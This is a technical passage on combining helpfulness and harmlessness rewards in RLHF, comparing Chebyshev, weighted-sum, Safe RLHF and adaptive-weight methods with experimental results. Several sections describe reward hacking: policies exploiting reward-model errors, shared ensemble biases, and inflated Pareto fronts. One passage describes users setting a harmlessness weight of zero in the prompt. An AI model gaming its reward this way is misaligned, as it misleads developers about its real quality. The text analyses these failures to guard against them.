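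The Chebyshev function also protects against rare but enormous errors in the reward model. If a strange response scores 1,000 for helpfulness, a weighted sum favours it however harmful it is, while its Chebyshev score still depends on its harmlessness. ParEGO's small extra term, a weighted sum multiplied by $\rho$, undoes this protection. With $\rho = 0.05$ and equal weights, the inflated score lowers the value to be minimised by about 25, far more than any harmlessness shortfall between 0 and 1 could add.

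Near the ends of the weight range, neither a weighted sum nor the Chebyshev function protects the quality with the lower weight. At a helpfulness weight of 0.95, a one-point gain in helpfulness offsets a 19-point loss in harmlessness under a weighted sum. Under the Chebyshev function, harmlessness affects the result only when its shortfall is more than 19 times the helpfulness shortfall. This can't happen if scores run from 0 to 1 and the helpfulness shortfall is 0.1. At a weight of 1, the harmlessness model has no influence, and only the KL penalty restrains the policy from exploiting the helpfulness model. ParEGO's eleven-vector lattice assigns all the weight to one reward in 18% of draws.

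### Searching for the highest scores

ParEGO's outer loop adds a second layer of selection, because it looks for the training runs with the best measured scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the effect for a system that draws $K$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the evaluator's errors have variance $v$ and no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the winner's score overstates its quality on average by at most

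$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

plus any offset shared by all the responses. The same argument applies to training runs. The limit is 2.8 standard deviations of the error for 50 runs and 3.3 for 250, so a longer search adds little extra overstatement if the errors keep the same spread.

Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of a run's apparent lead is real. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the real share is the variance of quality divided by the total variance, so when the runs vary as much in error as in quality, half of the winner's apparent lead is error.

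Scoring the best runs again on new prompts reduces the effect of random noise, but a policy that has learned to inflate its reward scores will do so on new prompts too. This inflation also depends on the settings that ParEGO tunes. A weak KL penalty or a high learning rate can give the policy more room to exploit the reward models, and expected improvement then favours similar settings.

A Pareto front drawn with the training reward models therefore looks better than the true one. For policies at (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), the hypervolume measured from (0, 0) is 0.41. Inflating every score by 0.1 raises it to 0.60, a 46% gain with no change in quality.

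In real training runs, reward inflation would probably vary along the front. Under a weighted sum, the pressure on a reward is its weight divided by $\beta$, so the most helpful policy is optimized hardest against the helpfulness model, and the most harmless policy against the harmlessness model. This makes each end of the front look further out than it is. Developers often take the reference point from those two runs, so inflation can distort the target too. If only the helpfulness model is easy to exploit, the helpfulness target is too high, and helpfulness seems to fall short at every weight.

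### Checks outside the training reward

The obvious check is to score the finished policies with reward models not used in training, but these need to be more independent than they usually are. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models that had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, and overrated the responses the others picked.

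Eisenstein and colleagues also compared two evaluators. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward models used in training. The other was a general language model that had never seen those data and was prompted to pick the better response. The language model detected more reward hacking. For ParEGO, this suggests using one evaluator to choose the next run and another, with different data and pretraining, to draw the final front, because an evaluator that guides the search is no longer held out.

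The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Human judges can also be misled, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing. Safety tests with a definite outcome, such as whether a response contains working instructions for a weapon, are harder to game.

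A KL limit caps the damage but doesn't make the reward model more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* adds that KL limits can fail when reward errors have heavy tails. For example, the starting model might give a certain response once in a million times, and the reward model might overrate it by 1,000 points. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.08, yet its average reward is 10 points higher. A bounded reward, such as the probability of beating a reference response, prevents this.

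Early stopping requires a way to tell when to stop. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method by Moskovitz and colleagues that first trains policies with no KL penalty and finds the reward at which true quality peaks. Later runs train only up to that value. It would also be a sensible Chebyshev reference point, since a target at the highest reachable score can push the policy past the peak. The developer would have to treat any reward above the target as zero shortfall, or training would continue past it. Finding the peak still requires a trusted measure of quality.

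### Taking the minimum over an ensemble

A developer can also train several reward models for the same quality and use the lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues that the lowest score is safe as long as at least one model does not overestimate, while a single large error can raise the mean. This formula is the same as the Chebyshev function with equal weights and equal targets, but here it guards against errors in measuring one quality instead of balancing two.

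The minimum in the Chebyshev function requires helpfulness and harmlessness scores with a common zero, for the reason given in the previous section. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to reward-model training that pulls the scores of the two responses in each comparison towards a sum of zero. A developer could use the same penalty to reduce offsets that vary by prompt before combining the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

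Ensembles of reward models picked better responses than a single model in Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation test. The response that a single reward model scored highest beat the starting model's response 85.3% of the time. Using the mean score of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when the models differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% when they were pretrained separately. Overall, they found that using the minimum score worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation. The minimum slightly beat the mean only with smaller reward models on the summarisation task.

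No rule for combining an ensemble's scores helps when all its members share the same error. After training for helpfulness against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every member gave the changed responses higher scores, so even the lowest score went up. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, training converges on the policy that scores best under the members' shared bias.

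Disagreement between members does not reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove that internal scores alone cannot identify such an error, because adding it to every judge leaves their differences unchanged. In one of their audits, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number to only about 1.8.

They also compared ways of combining five judges' scores to choose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Using the minimum score picked a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems and using the mean did so for 10.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

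### Harmlessness as a floor

Some researchers object to putting harmlessness on a trade-off curve at all. They argue that a developer should decide how much harm is acceptable and then make the policy as helpful as possible within that limit. Dai and colleagues built Safe RLHF on this idea. It maximises average helpfulness $J_R$ while keeping average harm $J_C$ at or below zero, by solving

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)\big]$$

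The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the policy is too harmful and falls when it is safely below the limit. Their harm model learns from safe and unsafe labels as well as comparisons, so a score of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe on every prompt. In each round, they collected new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrained both models. This also limits over-optimisation, because the models learn from the kind of text the policy now writes. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%.

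Safe RLHF beat training with seven fixed ratios of harmlessness to helpfulness, but this is weaker evidence against weights than it seems. A fixed ratio is a multiplier $\lambda$ that never changes, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* writes the problem for any fixed multiplier as a weighted sum. In theory, some fixed ratio gives the same policy as Safe RLHF. The seven ratios were 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the best ratio may lie between two of them. An adaptive multiplier finds it without a sweep, and changing the ratio during training may also help the optimiser.

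However, the adaptive multiplier can oscillate. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* shows that standard updates may converge only on average over the run, but the developer deploys the final policy. In a simple example, the policy and the multiplier spiral away from the solution. To address this, the paper bases each update on a prediction of the next one.

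A limit on average harm can also allow rare but extremely harmful responses. If 99 responses have a harm score of −1 and one has +50, the average is −0.49, which passes. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of harm with that of the starting model, from the mildest responses to the worst. The developer can put more weight on the worst cases, such as when the model is for medical use. Models trained this way were less harmful than those trained with Safe RLHF and about as helpful. But the constraint adds up the improvements and ignores any part of the distribution that gets worse. A policy can therefore satisfy it by making many responses slightly safer while the worst 1% become more dangerous, unless the weights concentrate on that 1%.

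*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final safety test. The method trains the policy under a stricter limit than necessary, measures harm on held-out prompts, and accepts the policy only if an upper confidence bound on average harm is below the threshold. Suppose average measured harm is 0.1 below the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1. At 95% confidence, the policy passes with 400 prompts but fails with 100. If no policy passes, the method returns none.

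ParEGO would need a stricter version of this test because it produces many candidates. If 50 runs were all just over the harm limit and each was tested separately with a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 92%. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% per run would reduce this to about 5%. Even then, the guarantee covers only the harm model's scores, so a policy that has learned to exploit that model's errors will still pass.

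### Restricting the weights

A developer can ensure that harmlessness always counts by restricting the random weights, for instance by drawing the helpfulness weight from between 0.2 and 0.6, but this does not cap the harm. In the earlier example with a full answer and a refusal, where each response leads by 2 points on one reward and $\beta = 0.2$, a policy optimized for a weighted sum still gives the full answer 88% of the time at a helpfulness weight of 0.6.

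The Chebyshev function gives a somewhat better guarantee. When the weighted shortfalls are equal, a helpfulness weight of at most 0.6 keeps the harmlessness shortfall to at most 1.5 times the helpfulness shortfall. This limit is still relative, so harmlessness can fall if helpfulness falls too. For example, if both targets are 1, the weights are equal, and the best policies have scores that add up to 1, the balanced policy has a harmlessness of 0.5. If harder prompts reduce the total to 0.6, its harmlessness drops to 0.3, whereas a floor of 0.5 would keep harmlessness at 0.5 and let helpfulness fall to 0.1.

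Weights and minimum requirements combine well. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* weights some objectives and sets minimum levels for others. A developer could set a minimum level of safety against severe harm and draw random weights only for the remaining trade-offs, such as between fuller and more cautious answers. In ParEGO's outer loop, the developer would discard every run that fails an independent safety test before comparing the rest.

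Restricting the range of weights matters most for a preference-conditioned policy, which can switch to any trade-off it has learned. If the weights are part of the prompt, a user may be able to type "Harmlessness: 0.0" and get the behaviour the policy learned for that weight. Filtering such requests is a weak defence because the behaviour remains in the model. It is safer to train only on weights the developer would deploy, then test whether the policy extrapolates when a user asks for others. Methods that apply the weights to the network's parameters leave the choice of trade-off to whoever runs the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does too, by setting the trade-off during text generation without changing the model. But if the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can choose the weights.

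## Optimising the Chebyshev objective, and what experiments found

The Chebyshev function is harder to optimise than a weighted sum because its gradient comes from one objective at a time. For a policy's average rewards, the function to minimise is

$$F(\theta) = \max_i\; w_i\big(z_i - J_i(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. If objective $k$ has the largest weighted shortfall, the gradient is $-w_k \nabla J_k(\theta)$, and the other reward has no influence. A policy that behaves like A in the earlier examples, with average rewards of (0.9, 0.2), has weighted shortfalls of 0.05 and 0.4 at equal weights. Training then raises harmlessness, whatever that does to helpfulness, until helpfulness has the larger weighted shortfall. At that point the gradient jumps to helpfulness.

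Near the best trade-off, these jumps keep the policy from settling. Suppose both weighted shortfalls are 0.25, and each training step lowers one and raises the other by 0.04. The first step gives 0.21 and 0.29, the second returns both to 0.25, and the cycle repeats. Smaller steps make the swings smaller but slow down the rest of training. Lin and colleagues report that, for convex objectives, getting within $\epsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps with the plain maximum and $1/\epsilon$ with a smooth replacement. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 10,000 steps versus 100, ignoring constants. Average rewards are not convex in a network's parameters, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

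None of this applies when the developer combines each response's rewards into a single score before averaging. The gradient of the average score is then $\mathbb{E}[s(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$, which doesn't involve the derivative of the score $s$, so a kink in $s$ does no harm. The maximum still discards information. A response with rewards (0.7, 0.2) gets the same Chebyshev score as one with (0.9, 0.2), so training does not favour the more helpful one. ParEGO's extra term separates their scores by 0.005.

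### Smoothing the maximum

Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with

$$g_\mu = \mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i(z_i - J_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ sets the amount of smoothing. With two objectives, $g_\mu$ is never below the true maximum and never more than $\mu \ln 2$ above it. Its gradient is

$$\nabla g_\mu = -\sum_i p_i\,w_i\,\nabla J_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{w_i(z_i-J_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{w_j(z_j-J_j)/\mu}}$$

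Every objective now contributes, with a share $p_i$ that changes gradually as the shortfalls change. For weighted shortfalls of 0.05 and 0.4 and $\mu = 0.1$, the shares are about 0.03 and 0.97. At each training step, the developer would estimate the two average rewards, compute the shares, and score each response with $p_1 w_1 r_1 + p_2 w_2 r_2$, so the step is an ordinary one on a weighted sum.

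Smoothing also breaks ties, which ParEGO needs its extra term to do. As long as both weights are positive, $g_\mu$ falls whenever either shortfall falls, so a policy that dominates another always gets the better value.

The drawback is that smoothing changes which policy is best. On the straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with both targets at 1 and no KL penalty, the plain Chebyshev function selects a helpfulness of exactly $w$. Setting the derivative of $g_\mu$ to zero gives

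$$\text{helpfulness} = w + \mu \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The table shows how this works out for several values of $\mu$.

| $\mu$ | Harmlessness share for shortfalls 0.05 and 0.4 | Helpfulness selected at $w = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 59% | 1 |

Smoothing pushes the selected policies towards the ends of the front. At $\mu = 0.1$, about a third of uniformly drawn weights select one of the two end points, compared with 7% at $\mu = 0.01$. With a lot of smoothing, the function behaves like a weighted sum and can no longer reach dents. For the three separate policies A, B and C, the smoothed function stops selecting C at equal weights once $\mu$ exceeds about 0.6.

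A developer who draws random weights to get an even spread of policies therefore wants a small $\mu$, but the optimiser works better with a larger one. The right size also depends on the scale of the rewards. If both reward models' scores were multiplied by ten, $\mu$ would have to be multiplied by ten to have the same effect.

### Mirror descent on the weights

Another approach keeps the plain maximum and learns the shares gradually. It uses the equivalent weighted sum described earlier, with weights proportional to $v_i w_i$, and searches for $v$ during training. Mirror descent starts from equal values of $v_i$ and updates them after each batch:

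$$v_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{v_i\,e^{\alpha w_i(z_i - J_i)}}{\sum_j v_j\,e^{\alpha w_j(z_j - J_j)}}$$

The objective with the larger weighted shortfall gains weight at a rate set by $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.3$ and the weighted shortfalls stay at 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, harmlessness has 53% of the weight after one step, 74% after ten and 97% after 33. The smooth formula with $\mu = 0.1$ gives harmlessness 97% of the weight immediately.

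When updates are slow, a single unlucky batch changes the weights little. However, the weights depend on all past shortfalls, not only the current ones. After those 33 steps, harmlessness would keep 97% of the weight even if the two shortfalls became equal, and it would lose that weight only after helpfulness had been behind for a while. The policy can therefore overshoot in one direction and then in the other.

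Qiu and colleagues connect the two approaches by showing that the smooth function equals a maximum over $v$ with an added entropy term, $-\mu \sum_i v_i \log v_i$, which pulls the weights towards equality. With this term, the error in learning $v$ shrinks like $1/(\mu T)$ over $T$ steps, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ without it. After 10,000 steps at $\mu = 0.1$, the error is about 0.001 with the term and 0.01 without it, again ignoring constants. The advantage disappears if $\mu$ is very small.

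### Nine merging methods compared

The most relevant experiments on language models come from Lu and Jiang, who compared nine existing ways of combining several rewards. Five, including the weighted sum and smooth Chebyshev, weight the rewards. The other four combine a separate gradient for each reward. They used the smooth Chebyshev function because it was more stable and did better than the plain one in their tests, and they optimised it with mirror descent.

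The main task was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It used three equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards: one for a correct answer, one for visible step-by-step structure, and one for a response shorter than the running average of earlier responses.

When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on a weighted sum of rewards, its accuracy reached about 0.50 early in training and then fell to 0.36, while its responses shrank to 113 tokens. When Lu and Jiang trained the same model on accuracy alone, it ended at 0.54 with 505-token responses. Most of the decline therefore came from training on several rewards together, not from general instability in reinforcement learning.

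Smooth Chebyshev ended with an accuracy of 0.44, slightly above the 0.42 of COVER, Lu and Jiang's own method, but its responses were three to four times as long. The difference in accuracy means little because it amounts to two of the 100 test problems, with only one run per method. In three repeated runs with its default accuracy target, COVER averaged only 0.35, about the same as the weighted sum.

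The pattern of higher accuracy and longer responses is more trustworthy because it recurred on both Qwen2.5 models when Lu and Jiang switched to GRPO. Clarity was also lower in those runs. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, smooth Chebyshev improved all three qualities together, as did most of the other methods.

The way the weights accumulate probably explains the longer responses. Lu and Jiang set each target to the highest reward any single response has earned so far. With pass-or-fail rewards, the target becomes 1 as soon as one response passes, but the average reward on a difficult objective never reaches 1. If accuracy averages 0.5 and clarity 0.95, the ratio of the accuracy weight to the clarity weight grows by about 4.6% per step with Lu and Jiang's settings, and after 100 steps accuracy counts 90 times as much. The run lasted 560 steps, so training may have come close to optimising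 accuracy alone.

This kind of target would be riskier with a learned reward model, because its scores may have no upper limit. If good responses score about 2 and one response scores 8 by exploiting an error in the model, good responses would fall about 6 short on that objective for the rest of training.

### Collapse to one-token answers

Smooth Chebyshev failed completely on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as length or formatting rules. The table gives averages over three runs. The "helpfulness" reward is only a word count, capped at 150 words.

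| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| COVER | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Lagrangian | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Smooth Chebyshev | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The Lagrangian method sets minimum levels for some rewards, as Safe RLHF does for harm. The model trained with the Lagrangian method followed the most instructions but fell short of the 0.85 minimum set for conciseness.

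Under smooth Chebyshev, the policy ended up answering every request with a single token. By then helpfulness had the largest possible shortfall, so mirror descent must have been shifting weight towards it. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the sampled responses. If all the samples are one token long, they get the same helpfulness reward, so no weight on that reward can bring back longer answers.

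A policy that learned to refuse everything could get stuck in the same way. The Chebyshev function would put nearly all the weight on helpfulness, but by then the policy would no longer be producing helpful answers to reinforce. A KL penalty strong enough to keep some full answers among the samples would help. Lu and Jiang used a weak KL coefficient of 0.001.

### When one reward rises and another falls

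Lu and Jiang's covariance law, introduced earlier, predicts whether a small training step will raise or lower each average reward. For a weighted sum, the covariance that matters for reward $m$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

where $s$ is the merged score. A reward falls when its own contribution is smaller than the negative contribution of the others.

If the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness is about −0.68, as estimated earlier from Lee and colleagues' rankings, and both rewards have the same spread, then helpfulness rises at first only if $w_1 > 0.68\,w_2$, and harmlessness only if $w_2 > 0.68\,w_1$. Both rise only when the helpfulness weight is between about 0.40 and 0.60. A Chebyshev method that puts 97% of the weight on the lagging reward is far outside this range, so the other reward will fall.

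The law covers only one small step, and the covariances change as the policy changes. They were a useful warning sign on IFEval, where helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended slightly below its starting level under the weighted sum. On MATH-500, however, accuracy fell from its peak even though almost no prompts had a negative covariance.

COVER uses the law to adjust the weights of a weighted sum. After each batch, it computes the covariance between each reward and the size of the update each response receives, and adds it to a moving average $\bar c_m$. If that average is below a target $c_m^*$, COVER raises the weight:

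$$\log w_m \;\leftarrow\; \log w_m + \eta\,\max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m)$$

With Lu and Jiang's $\eta$ of 0.05, an average of 0.05 and a target of 0.15, the weight grows by 0.5% per step and is 2.7 times as large after 200 steps. COVER never lowers a weight directly, but raising one weight reduces the others' shares.

Both COVER and mirror descent work on the logarithms of the weights. Mirror descent adds weight to an objective that is far from its target, even if it is improving quickly, while COVER adds weight to one that the current updates hardly improve, even if it is already excellent.

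Raising COVER's accuracy target to 0.40 made its results on MATH-500 look much like smooth Chebyshev's. The accuracy weight grew to 74% of the total, final accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.44, and responses lengthened from 116 to 189 tokens. COVER still uses a weighted sum at every step, so the gain in accuracy doesn't require a Chebyshev function and may only require more weight on accuracy.

Lu and Jiang also tested whether the timing of the weight changes matters by fixing the weights on IFEval at COVER's average values. The fixed weights gave lower scores for following instructions (0.68 against 0.71) but higher scores for helpfulness (0.76 against 0.73). Lu and Jiang take this as evidence that timing matters, but the difference could equally be a small move along the same trade-off.

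### Weights that follow the gradients

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, the earlier paper by Lu, Jiang and others, adjusts the weights using a third signal. It computes a separate gradient for each objective and multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta I_i/\mu}$, where

$$I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle$$

and $\mu$ here limits how fast the weights move. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in a direction that also helps the others. For example, if the helpfulness gradient has length 2, the harmlessness gradient has length 1 and the angle between them is 120 degrees, then $I$ is 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. The weight moves to helpfulness even if harmlessness is much further behind. Doubling the units of a reward also doubles its gradient, so this method depends on reward scale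 too.

On MATH-500 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GRPO, the method reached an accuracy of 0.836 with 650 tokens per response and a clarity of 0.980. The three fixed weightings had nearly the same accuracy but used 831 to 861 tokens per response and had a clarity of at most 0.960. When the results are reported this way, the adaptive weights look clearly better.

But in another set of the paper's GRPO runs, which used a constant learning rate, fixed weights that favoured conciseness and clarity reached 0.837, 650 tokens and 0.970, almost the same as the adaptive result. Part of the apparent gain may therefore come from training settings that suited the fixed weights badly. The adaptive method did better with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, where accuracy rose to 0.802 from at most 0.764.

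The same paper also tests a method based on hypervolume, which keeps the developer's weights fixed and multiplies the whole merged reward by a factor that ranges from 0.5, when the latest policy adds nothing to the front, to almost 2, when it adds a lot. This factor is the same for every response in a batch, so it would cancel out if GRPO divided rewards by their standard deviation within each group, as it usually does. In that case, the differences from the fixed-weight GRPO runs, up to 0.018 in accuracy and 82 tokens in length, roughly indicate how much these results vary by chance.

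The paper reports only limited gains from adaptive weights when two objectives conflicted, as in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral and Llama 3.1 models, where shorter responses were less accurate. Helpfulness and harmlessness may be closer to this case than to the Qwen3 results. The method also doesn't let developers specify their preferences, so it finds one compromise instead of a range.

### Proteins and robots

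The strongest results for smooth Chebyshev come from the protein-design tests by Bhatnagar and colleagues mentioned earlier, which covered three protein language models and three datasets. Their method, STOMP, extends DPO to several objectives and learns from a fixed dataset. It applies the smooth function to whole training objectives rather than to each response's rewards, so it belongs with the methods that combine averages.

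It is hard to draw conclusions about assistants from STOMP for two reasons. It both standardises each reward and changes how the rewards are combined, and either change could explain its lead over earlier methods. It also trains on a fixed dataset, which removes the danger of a collapse like the one on IFEval, because good examples of every quality stay in the data however the policy changes.

Yin and Shen, in *ST-PARM*, leave the protein model unchanged and steer it during generation with a small reward model, which they train with the smooth Chebyshev function. The user chooses the trade-off when generating sequences. One of their reasons for this approach is that ordinary pairwise training can amplify the noise of unreliable evaluators, a problem that learned helpfulness and harmlessness scores share.

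In robotics, *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) varies the amount of smoothing during training. Strong smoothing gives steady gradients early on, and weak smoothing gives an accurate trade-off at the end (see the table of $\mu$ values above). The paper compares its method with the plain Chebyshev function, the weighted sum and fixed values of $\mu$ from 0.01 to 10. Many of the results overlap once variation between runs is taken into account, so a well-chosen fixed $\mu$ may be nearly as good.

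### Tests on helpfulness and harmlessness

Lu and Jiang ran one experiment on safety data, but it could not reveal a trade-off. They scored harmlessness with a classifier that detects toxic language, and the model already scored 0.999 before training. Politely worded instructions for a weapon could also score well on such a test. They again measured helpfulness by word count, and they report results only for the weighted sum and COVER.

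The experiment shows a weakness of COVER. A reward that is already at its maximum hardly varies between responses, so its covariance is close to zero. COVER counts low covariance as neglect, so it raised the harmlessness weight at every step, from a third of the total to about 70%. A Chebyshev rule would have lowered the weight, because harmlessness's shortfall was almost zero.

In a Stanford student project, Nair, Singh and Tran (2025, *Default Project Final Report*) tried the Chebyshev function on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. They used a language-model judge to score training examples for helpfulness, coherence and factuality, and kept the half with the best Chebyshev scores. They ran out of computing budget before finishing one pass through the data, so there is no result to compare. They also proposed adding the Chebyshev score of the preferred responses to the DPO loss.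 This extra term has no gradient, because the responses come from a fixed dataset and their scores do not depend on the policy's parameters.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the complete recipe, which combines random weights, a Chebyshev function, and reinforcement learning against learned helpfulness and harmlessness reward models. Panacea came close, but its Chebyshev results use preference pairs without reward models. MAESTRO used random weights and learned rewards, but combined the rewards with a weighted sum.

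A developer could run the missing experiment at little expense by training two preference-conditioned policies with the same weight draws and KL budget, one on a weighted sum and the other on a smooth Chebyshev score, and having independent judges evaluate both. A fair comparison would match policies by the trade-off they reach, not by their nominal weights, because the same weight vector means different things under the two functions.
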